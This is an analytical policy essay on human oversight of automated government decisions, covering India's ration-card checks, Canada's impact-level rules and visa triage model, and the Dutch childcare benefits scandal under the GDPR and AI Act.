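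Calculating an error rate for the system would require visiting a random sample of the households it had checked, both tagged and untagged, and comparing what they own with what the software had concluded. Sorting the results by religion, caste, language and type of household would then show whether the errors amount to algorithmic bias. The published totals are not enough to do either, but they do show that officials, after a court ordered them to check, found 15,471 applications that deserved a card. Each application represents a family, and some of these families had presumably gone without a card for years.

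The courts also ruled on individual cases. Maher Bee lives in a rented flat in Hyderabad with her five children and her husband, whose left leg is paralysed from polio and who can't drive. The family applied for a card in 2018, and in 2021 the state rejected the application on the grounds that they owned a four-wheeler, which they did not. She told the reporters that she was paying dealers ten rupees a kilogram, instead of three, for subsidised rice they had siphoned off. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible to receive a card when the state next issued new ones.

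## Canada: human decisions by impact level, and the triage of visa applications

Canada's federal government has a binding rule about when a human must make the final decision, which India's guidelines lack. A department that wants to use an automated decision system fills in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. A person has to decide each case at the two highest levels, while the software may decide alone at the two lowest. The model that sorts visitor visa applications, one of the best documented systems under these rules, is at Level II.

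The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees departments' spending and management, amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American risk framework to Canadian rules. The same paper reports that in the national AI strategy of June 2026, the government chose narrower measures on privacy, deepfakes and particular sectors over a general AI act. The Directive is therefore likely to remain the main federal text on automated decisions about individuals.

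### Systems that only advise

The Directive covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes systems whose output an officer merely takes into account, such as scores, summaries, recommendations and estimates of fraud. Information that software assembles by fuzzy matching also counts, so the Directive would cover a tag like the one that labelled Bismillah Bee a car owner in Telangana.

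The Directive can apply to a system whatever technique it uses. Hand-written rules can fall under it if the people who wrote them drew on experience and judgment, whereas software that applies an age limit straight from a regulation does not. The Directive also protects non-Canadians living outside Canada, which matters for visa applications.

The Directive has large gaps, however. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits, or the provinces, which run social assistance. A low-income family may therefore get much of its public money from bodies that don't have to follow it. The Directive also doesn't cover the armed forces, national security systems, or systems from before April 2020 that no department has significantly modified.

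### What a department owes at each level

Departments have some duties at every impact level. Before launch, they must have a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias, and after launch they must monitor outcomes on a schedule. They must also tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties increase with the impact level. The table lists these as they stood in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, except for the peer review row, which follows the government's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

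| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | Human | Human |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, separate reports |
| Staff training | Use and general explanation | Same as Level I | Technical training as well, repeated | Same as Level III |
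| Notice to clients | In plain language, through every service channel | Same as Level I | Must also point to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General account of the system, published | Also individual reasons for each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

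The 2023 version of the Directive, which predates the amendments, already contained the rule on human decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, still gave it as the rule in November 2026. The 2023 version required "specific human intervention points" at Levels III and IV without describing what the human should do. Under the consultation draft, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and could override them. This is closer to meaningful human involvement because it gives the reviewer a task, but the draft still doesn't set a minimum amount of time per case or give the reviewer the error rates for different groups.

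Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's standard method for assessing how a policy affects different groups, including by age, disability and race as well as gender. Under the draft, a department must assess how the system, its data and the final decision are likely to affect different groups, and set out how it will address the risks. It should cite data "where possible" and otherwise identify what data is missing. A department with no figures on disabled applicants, for example, could therefore complete the analysis by reporting that it has none, and a reviewer would at least know where to look.

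The draft also contained a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use those records to correct the system. The benefits office in the first section needed this kind of record.

### How the questionnaire produces a level

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has the same general purpose as the fundamental rights assessment that the European AI Act requires of some public bodies, but it produces a numerical score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

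| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project, including who the clients are | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Canada's scoring system links human oversight to the protection of vulnerable groups, two requirements that most national texts keep apart. A department scores points if its system serves "equity-denied groups", the official Canadian term for groups that face discrimination or other barriers, or if it affects disabled people. Enough points trigger the requirement for a human decision-maker. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gave "vulnerability of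 clients" as its example here and suggested socioeconomic and geographic evidence. The newer wording relies more on a list of groups, but still includes an instruction for departments to find out about their clients' needs and the barriers they may face.

The connection between a system's effects on people and the requirement for a human decision is rather weak, because the points for those effects are added to points for everything else. A system that scored the maximum for project, decision and impact, and nothing for its technology or data, would have 82 points, or 48.5%. That is Level II, where no human has to decide. A system with the maximum for technology and data, and no points for its effects on anyone, would have 87 points, or 51.5%, and would need a human for every decision. No real system would score like either of these, but the examples show how much sensitive or unstructured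 data can count compared with the harm a wrong decision does.

A further 41 questions, worth 75 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, its raw risk score falls by 15%.

Suppose a model that helps to decide disability benefit claims scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also gets 60 of the 75 mitigation points, it multiplies the risk score by 0.85, which lowers it to 83.3, or 49.3% of the maximum. The model is now at Level II, and the Directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision on a claim, although the claimants and the consequences of an error are the same. With 59 mitigation points, the score would not be reduced, and a human would still have to make the final decision. The reduction can move any model with a raw score from 51% to about 58.8%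 from Level III to Level II.

The discount is defensible because it rewards departments for testing their data, keeping audit trails and setting up an appeal process, and a system with all of these is probably safer. But the mitigation measures address different problems. Some of the points are for privacy, and removing names from a dataset does not help a claimant whose case the model got wrong. Consultation is worth only 10 points, so a department could consult nobody and still reach 60. Canada could easily apply the human-decision rule to the raw score and keep the discount for other purposes.

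Oddly, a department that can't answer a question is instructed to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious on a mitigation question, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But on a risk question, a department that doesn't know how its system performs for some group of clients is scored as if the risk were lower.

The department scores its own system, and the main outside check is peer review. The reviewer first confirms the level by comparing the answers with the documents. If the answers need correcting, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them. This seems a good procedure, but peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I will not need a reviewer who could find the mistake.

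Level I systems can affect people's income. For example, the federal AI register, described below, lists an employment insurance model that identifies cases where a recalculation would not change the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The rules at the time therefore required no peer review, no Gender-based Analysis Plus and no notice. If a claimant asks about her file, an officer does the recalculation. But a claimant whom the model has wrongly passed over may well not ask, because the department did not have to tell her that a model was involved. The 2024 draft proposed notice at every level, which would help such claimants.

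### How the visa model sorts applications

Most visitors who need a visa for Canada apply from abroad for a temporary resident visa. An officer must decide whether the applicant is eligible and whether she is admissible. Eligibility includes whether she will leave at the end of her stay, and admissibility concerns matters such as security and criminal records.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department responsible, began to sort these applications by computer in 2018. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the first version was a pilot on online applications from China. In January 2022 IRCC (2022) extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It works in roughly this order:

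1. The system looks for routine applications. In IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the example is certain clients whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.
2. It approves the eligibility of routine applicants automatically. An officer then checks their admissibility and makes the final decision, and can reopen the question of eligibility if something in the file calls for it.
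3. It sorts the remaining applications by complexity and assigns them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves.

The system can therefore approve part of an application, but according to the department's 2022 announcement it "never refuses or recommends refusing applications". IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other tools that can give final approval to some applications without an officer. One handles electronic travel authorisations, a simpler permit for travellers who don't need a visa, and the other handled emergency travel from Ukraine.

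The sorting rules come partly from officers and partly from a decision tree, a model that assigns each case to a category through a series of simple questions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 review of the model by the National Research Council, a federal research body. Refusals were a small share of the data, so the developers used under-sampling, leaving out some of the more common cases so that refusals made up a larger share of the training data. The reviewers praised the method as "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

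The department assessed its own system as Level II. It rated the effects on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts files, automates only positive findings and follows the legislation. At Level II, the Directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision. Officers decide refusals because the department designed the system that way. The department could change that design without breaking the Directive's human-decision rule, as long as the system stayed at Level II.

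### Whether a system that only approves can be unfair

Automating only approvals is a sensible precaution. If the model wrongly favours an applicant, she gets a visa that an officer might have refused, though an officer still checks her admissibility. Unlike the software's mistakes in Telangana, which took food away from people, a mistake here at worst leaves an officer to decide the application, as would have happened without the software.

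That comparison looks at one applicant at a time, but the system can still create a difference between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 eligible people apply from each of two countries. Many from the first have visited Canada before, and few from the second have. Officers treat everyone alike and wrongly refuse 10% of the eligible people whose eligibility they assess.

| | First country | Second country |
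| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligibility approved by the model | 600 | 200 |
| Eligibility left to an officer | 400 | 800 |
| Wrongly refused by an officer | 40 | 80 |

Eligible applicants from the second country are twice as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the model has refused nobody and the officers are not prejudiced. They are also more likely to wait. Previous visits would be a proxy for nationality, since people from countries whose citizens Canada has often refused will have fewer past approvals. Nobody in the second country is worse off than if officers had assessed every file, so one could defend the arrangement as a benefit that happens to reach some people first, though it is harder to defend if the two countries' citizens are equally eligible.

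It is unknown whether the real system produces such a gap. The published assessment gives little detail on which features the model uses or how it defines complexity. It describes a process for testing for bias, but says repeatedly that many of the supporting documents are not public. The share of eligible applicants that the model clears, broken down by nationality, would largely show whether the gap exists.

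The department has also tried to prevent automation bias. Officers don't learn the rules behind the sorting, and the system gives them no analysis of the file, so they have no score to defer to. They may still draw conclusions when a file reaches them without an automatic approval, and nothing in the published account rules this out. Officers who don't know the rules also can't notice when one works badly for some kind of applicant. Somebody else has to monitor the results by group, and the 2024 draft's duty to use complaints and overrides to correct the system would be a good place to start.

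### What applicants make of it

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das and colleagues compared the official account with what applicants tell each other. They coded the department's assessment and the National Research Council's review for their treatment of bureaucratic process, human discretion and the algorithm. They also collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit, going back to June 2021, and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers closely read the posts in those groups, which numbered roughly 160, or about 5% of the total.

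They found three mismatches, which they call asymmetries. The first concerns knowledge. Experts can interpret the decision tree, but applicants can't tell what the department wants from them, so they compare bank balances and refusal letters to guess. The study's title comes from a post about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it, and an officer refused him because his assets were insufficient for the purpose of travel.

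The second mismatch is about where people apply from. Applicants often asked whether their passport, their country or a US visa would affect the outcome. The assessment discusses testing for gender bias, but has little on nationality or wealth.

The third is about official processing times, which some people reported had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. One woman applied for her parents to visit in the summer and was refused. She then found out she was pregnant and applied again because she needed their help. The official assessment treats the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but a visa that comes after the birth would help her much less.

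The study is convincing about the official documents but weaker on the system's effects. Its roughly 160 self-selected Reddit posts are not a representative sample of applicants, as the researchers acknowledge, and people who were refused or waited a long time probably post more than people whose visas came quickly. Most of the posters don't know whether the software played any part in their case, and by the department's account, an officer made every refusal they describe. The researchers also argue that routine applicants gain most from the faster processing, which must be true of the direct benefit. But if automatic approvals free officers to work on difficult files, the applicants with those files could wait less too, and forum posts can't show whether they do.

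The posts do give reason to doubt that a human refusal is a safeguard. In the transit case, a human made the final decision, a protection the Directive reserves for Levels III and IV, and the result still looks arbitrary. *CILA’s Recommendations on Addressing Arbitrary Temporary Resident Application Refusals* (2025), a letter to the department from the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, makes a similar complaint. It asked the department to deal with common administrative errors so that applicants would not have to raise the same one several times.

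Speed may be part of the explanation. Since 2018 officers have also used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that summarizes applications. Lawyers and advocates have complained that officers sometimes rely on the summary instead of the full file, and that standard refusal templates produce generic reasons. The department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Both could be right, because officers could make every decision themselves and still read less of the file.

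### Published assessments and the AI register

The immigration department has published more assessments than its critics might expect. It told parliament in IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) that it had published seven. Its current web page lists nine tools that automate part of a decision, and eight of them have a completed assessment. The ninth, for electronic travel authorisations, predates the requirement. In November 2025, the department added an assessment of a model that handles study permit extensions to the Government of Canada's open data portal.

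The peer review of the visitor visa system is less satisfactory. According to the record for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review dates from 2018, before the Directive, and doesn't cover everything the Directive requires. In 2018 the system was a pilot for applications from one country, and the department has since extended it to applications worldwide. Assessing how it performs for applicants from Nigeria or Iran, for example, would require a separate review. The record was last modified on 27 January 2025, according to the Government of Canada's portal, so it predates the new version of the questionnaire.

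It is also unclear which tools need an assessment. The department lists the assessment as "not required" for four of its triage tools, because they assign files to officers and neither make nor recommend a decision. One of them handles returning seasonal farm workers from Mexico, who depend on a permit for their livelihood. All four use rules that officers wrote. Under the scope guide, triage by rules defined in legislation is excluded, but rules drawn from officers' experience and judgment can bring a system within scope. The farm worker tool does not need an assessment if it only sends files to whichever office is free, but one seems to be due if it separates easy cases from suspicious ones. The department lists the assessment as "in progress" for the tool that puts application data into one spreadsheet, which is evidently Chinook.

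Even the federal AI register, published in November 2025, may not allow a government-wide comparison between the number of published assessments and the number of systems that need one. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register, which belong to 42 institutions. About 39% (some 160 systems) were already in production, and 44% were in development. Only 21.4% (about 88 systems) used personal information, but another 24.4% of entries didn't specify their data.

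None of these figures is a count of the systems that need an assessment. Many entries are chatbots, transcription tools and legal search engines, which usually make no decisions about people. The researchers found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The Directive can still apply to these, because a tool that only officials see can shape a decision about a member of the public. One such tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, looks for "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening, and might qualify for the national security exclusion.

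According to Das and colleagues, each register entry gives details such as the system's purpose, status, developer and data sources. Das and colleagues do not mention a field for the impact level or a link to the assessment, so an outsider would have to match the two sets of documents by hand and judge from a short description whether each system was in scope. They also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Because they relied on the text of the register, their findings can't show whether the training took place.

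The government describes this register as an early version and plans to replace it after consultation. Adding each system's impact level, the date of its last assessment and the reason for any exemption would make the comparison straightforward. The comparison would still not reveal every missing assessment, because officials compiled the register from existing sources, including published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. A system that had never been assessed or asked about could easily be missing from the register too.

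## The Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal and the European rules on human review

Canada doesn't show visa officers the rules it uses to sort applications, so that the rules don't influence their decisions. The Dutch benefits office did something similar between 2013 and 2019. Its software picked out claims for childcare and rent benefit, and officials checked those claims without knowing why the software had chosen them. In the same years, the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay money they had already spent on childcare. The childcare benefits scandal is a hard test for rules on human review, because a person decided every case the software selected.

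Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, pays in advance based on what parents report and checks afterwards, so a mistake can lead to months of overpayments that parents then have to repay. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political decisions. Pressure to tackle fraud increased after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

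### How the software chose claims

Two official documents explain most of how the software worked. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. The state secretary for finance explained the software to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer) in a 2021 letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*.

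Once a month, the office's main system drafted decisions based on what people had reported, such as a new income or extra hours of care. Before the office paid any money, its "risk classification model" compared each draft with thousands of earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials received the claims with the highest scores. An employee told the data protection authority that these were the top 100, while the office said they were all claims above 0.8 plus the next highest. The number also depended on how many staff were available.

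The model used several dozen indicators, which for childcare benefit included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. It gave more weight to indicators that more clearly separated correct from incorrect claims in the examples. A small parental contribution to the fees often counted heavily, because officials had found more errors in such claims.

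At first the examples came from ordinary manual checks. Later the office added claims that the model had selected and others chosen at random. This can create a feedback loop, because a model that selects mostly single parents' claims for review will then learn mainly from single parents' mistakes. Random checks reduce this effect if there are enough of them.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without a Dutch passport, who sometimes had trouble with the forms. The model treated someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality as Dutch, and made no distinction between a Swede and a Ghanaian, who both counted as not Dutch. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but could not by itself put a claim in the top group.

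The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the indicator served even its stated purpose poorly. EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality can receive the benefit, as can people from outside the EU with a valid residence permit. The model raised their scores as well as those of foreigners who did not qualify. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a permit would have predicted eligibility better and affected fewer people. The authority therefore concluded that the office had used nationality unnecessarily and in a discriminatory way.

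By then the office had already removed the nationality indicator, from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it no longer helped to predict errors. According to a later letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the model also used a proxy, the age of a person's citizen service number. The office's documentation described this as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. Recent immigrants could therefore score higher even without the nationality field.

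### What the reviewing officials knew

The officials who received the selected claims saw neither the score nor the indicators behind it. They checked whether the claim met the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. Until the check was over, new claimants received nothing, sometimes for several months, and people who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount.

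Officials had no score to defer to and seem to have exercised some judgment. The model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit, according to Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of their outcomes. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases, so they left it unchanged or raised it in most of the others.

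However, the office applied the law very strictly until the end of 2019, so a reduction did not necessarily mean that the claim was seriously wrong. An official could stop the childcare benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Suppose, hypothetically, that a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €11,000 and the mother owed €1,000. If she paid only €900, the office could demand the whole €11,000 back. The official who sent that demand would have looked at the file and applied the rule as the office understood it.

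Paperwork added to the problem. Parents sometimes failed to send documents, and the office sometimes lost them or recorded them badly. The 2024 study in the Eerste Kamer's papers examined 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model. In the 600 childcare files selected by the model, officials asked for documents 448 times and received no complete answer 221 times. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases. In some procedures the office stopped the payment in the same letter as the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed. Of the 67 parents in this group who challenged the result, 46 succeeded. The researchers balanced the sample by outcome, so these figures are not rates for all claimants, but they suggest that many decisions could not withstand review.

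The study's main finding is that officials treated people selected by the model no more harshly than people selected in other ways. Parents with high benefits, the comparison group for childcare benefit, received even fewer reminders (14 for 197 incomplete answers). The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. Employees of the benefits office did the counting, and two professors validated the design and results. They did not judge whether any individual decision was right, so equal treatment could mean that officials were equally harsh to everyone.

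Officials could not see the pattern in the files they received. When the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores in 2019, it found a disproportionate number of people who lived in cities, had no Dutch nationality, earned less than €20,000 or had no partner. The later analysis of about 79,000 people whom officials had checked between 2014 and 2019 also found that single people, those on low incomes and non-Dutch nationals were overrepresented. Low-income families receive the highest benefits, which explains part of the difference, but the state secretary could not rule out bias. He also conceded that the office had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield without thinking enough about its overall results.

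Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the model adapted itself "with no meaningful human oversight". The government says that employees always made the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because an employee decided on each selected file (a human in the loop), but until 2019 apparently nobody compared the selected people with everyone else (a human on the loop).

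### The families and the state of compensation

About 69,500 parents had applied for redress when applications closed at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on officielebekendmakingen.nl, the government's publication site. Not all of them were victims. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, the government said it had paid more than €1.7 billion in basic compensation by the end of 2025, and a recognised parent received about €40,400 on average. These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents. About 60% of them received the minimum of €30,000.

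Even this number is in dispute. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) repeats the finding and adds that the ministry will not ask for the money back. If NRC is right, the number of parents the office wronged may be closer to 20,000. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

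The model selected fewer of these families than is often assumed. In the count published in January 2024, only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected were recognised victims, or roughly one in eight of the 42,000. The true share may be a little higher because the office had not finished its assessments. Other parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare providers, in which officials also used nationality. In one investigation, they retrieved the details of every applicant with Ghanaian nationality since January 2013, although their own scan of the case had found no link between nationality and abuse. The model may have contributed to these investigations too, because the office attached the model's scores to reports of possible fraud, and the team that assessed those reports helped decide when to start an investigation.

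Families often suffered further harm after the authorities reclaimed their benefits. Amnesty describes debt, job losses, evictions, mental illness and divorce. In some families the authorities also took children into care. In its letter of September 2026, published as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government describes how state interventions accumulated, beginning with the wrongful demands for repayment.

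By the end of 2025, the office responsible for redress had completed its full assessments for all parents except some it had trouble reaching. Parents with further losses, such as a house or a career, can claim more, and many are still waiting. The government wants to make each of them an offer by the end of 2027. SGH, the foundation that handles most of these claims, was closing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The finance ministry's online desk can make an offer within a month, a third of the time SGH takes, but four out of five parents choose SGH, where they tell their story and the foundation works out the damages. Some parents may also want to avoid filling in another form from the ministry.

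The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the scandal. The ruling came more than thirteen years after the model's first monthly run.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

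Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, seems to be the European rule most relevant to such a system. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

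Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined two kinds of decision in the benefits office. The office granted most benefits without any human involvement. Dutch law permits this for a public task if the decisions apply fixed legal criteria and do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The risk model did profile people, but an employee assessed the claims it selected, so the authority held that Article 22 did not apply to it. This kept the model outside the strictest rule, regardless of what the employee knew about why a claim had been selected. The authority has since published guidance on what human intervention must involve, while the United Kingdom, which inherited Article 22, has replaced it with its own rules.

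On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid the rules this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

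The court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that officials follow in 65% of cases, or one used only to choose whose file they open.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer and an agency

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk systems even if they only advise, so these duties don't depend on the word "solely". Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a minor or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A new version of the Dutch model would therefore be high-risk.

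Article 14 requires the provider, who develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
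- intervene or stop it

The Act usually requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It does not require this for decisions about benefits, although losing a year's childcare money can do as much damage as a mistaken identification.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's rights, and tell people that they are subject to it. Meaningful human involvement requires authority, competence, information and time. Article 26 includes the first two, and Article 14 largely deals with information. Neither mentions time, although an agency would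 struggle to argue that an official with two minutes for each file has the necessary support. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms someone.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they may suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency then sends the results to the supervisory authority. Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, the assessment does not trigger stricter review when the expected outcome for some group is worse.

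The Act mentions vulnerable people mostly in other places. Article 5 bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban covers manipulation, so it doesn't apply when a benefits office wrongly suspects a single mother. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. Under Article 7, when the European Commission extends the list of high-risk uses, it must consider, among other things, whether people are in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer because of their status, knowledge or economic circumstances. This defines vulnerability by situation, and the preamble applies the definition to benefit claimants, who typically depend on the money and on the authority that pays it. But Article 14 doesn't mention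 them, so the overseer of a benefits system need not know which claimants are least able to cope with an error. The rights assessment is the only document in which the agency has to write about vulnerable groups and human oversight together.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to move the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, attributes the delay to a shortage of technical standards and of bodies able to certify systems. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into compliance, and the guide lists no change to that date.

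The amendments also changed two other rules that affect human review. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now need only take measures to support that knowledge. But a new Article 4a makes it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Agencies have often said they couldn't test for discrimination because privacy law kept them from knowing who belonged to which group.

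### The rules applied to the Dutch model

The table compares how the benefits office ran the model with what these rules require, as if they had all been in force in 2013.

| Rule | What the office could have pointed to | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, as the authority read it in 2020 | An employee assessed each selected claim | None |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Employees did not see the score | Might have reached the delay in payment |
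| GDPR, lawful and fair use of data | Staff experience of errors by foreign applicants | Would have removed the nationality field |
| AI Act Article 14 | Employees could leave a claim unchanged | Met in part |
| AI Act Article 26 | Trained staff with authority to decide, regular technical evaluations | Largely met on paper |
| AI Act Article 27 | A statement that a person checks each claim | Best chance of revealing the harm, if done honestly |

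The SCHUFA ruling would help a parent most if she challenged the delay in payment instead of the final decision. After selection, the office delayed the new payment, apparently without anyone considering whether the family could manage. The score largely determined who had to wait, and several months without childcare money is arguably a significant effect. If a court accepted this, the office would have serious difficulty defending the delay, because the Dutch exception for automated decisions doesn't cover profiling. A challenge to the demand for repayment would be weaker, because an official made that demand after seeing documents, without knowing the score, and in at least 30% of cases officials did not reduce the benefit at all.

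Article 14 would have required the office to change what it told its staff, because officials can't interpret a score or notice that it is odd if they don't know it exists. Yet showing them the score might have made matters worse, because an official who sees 0.93 may look harder for a missing receipt. The office could have kept the score from the people who handled files and given a separate team the results by nationality, income and household type. The Act seems to allow this, since different people can carry out different parts of the oversight, but an agency could also comply by training all its officials and giving them an override button.

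To complete the rights assessment, the benefits office would have had to write down that the model selected mainly single parents with little money, and that a parent who made a small mistake could owe a whole year's benefit. It would have been difficult to state both facts and still describe a manual check as a safeguard. But the agency that wants the system writes the assessment, and the precedent is discouraging. The GDPR had required an assessment of high-risk data processing since May 2018, but the office did not formally adopt the one for this model until March 2021, sixteen months after it had stopped using the model.

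The data protection authority did eventually enforce the fairness principle. It found the violation in 2020 and fined the finance minister in December 2021. It had begun to investigate after a tip in April 2017, and that July the tax authority told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The head of the benefits office corrected that statement in 2019. A deputy national ombudsman had already questioned the nationality field in 2013. Removing the field then would have spared some people a check, but their income, debts and the age of their citizen numbers would still have been inputs to the model.

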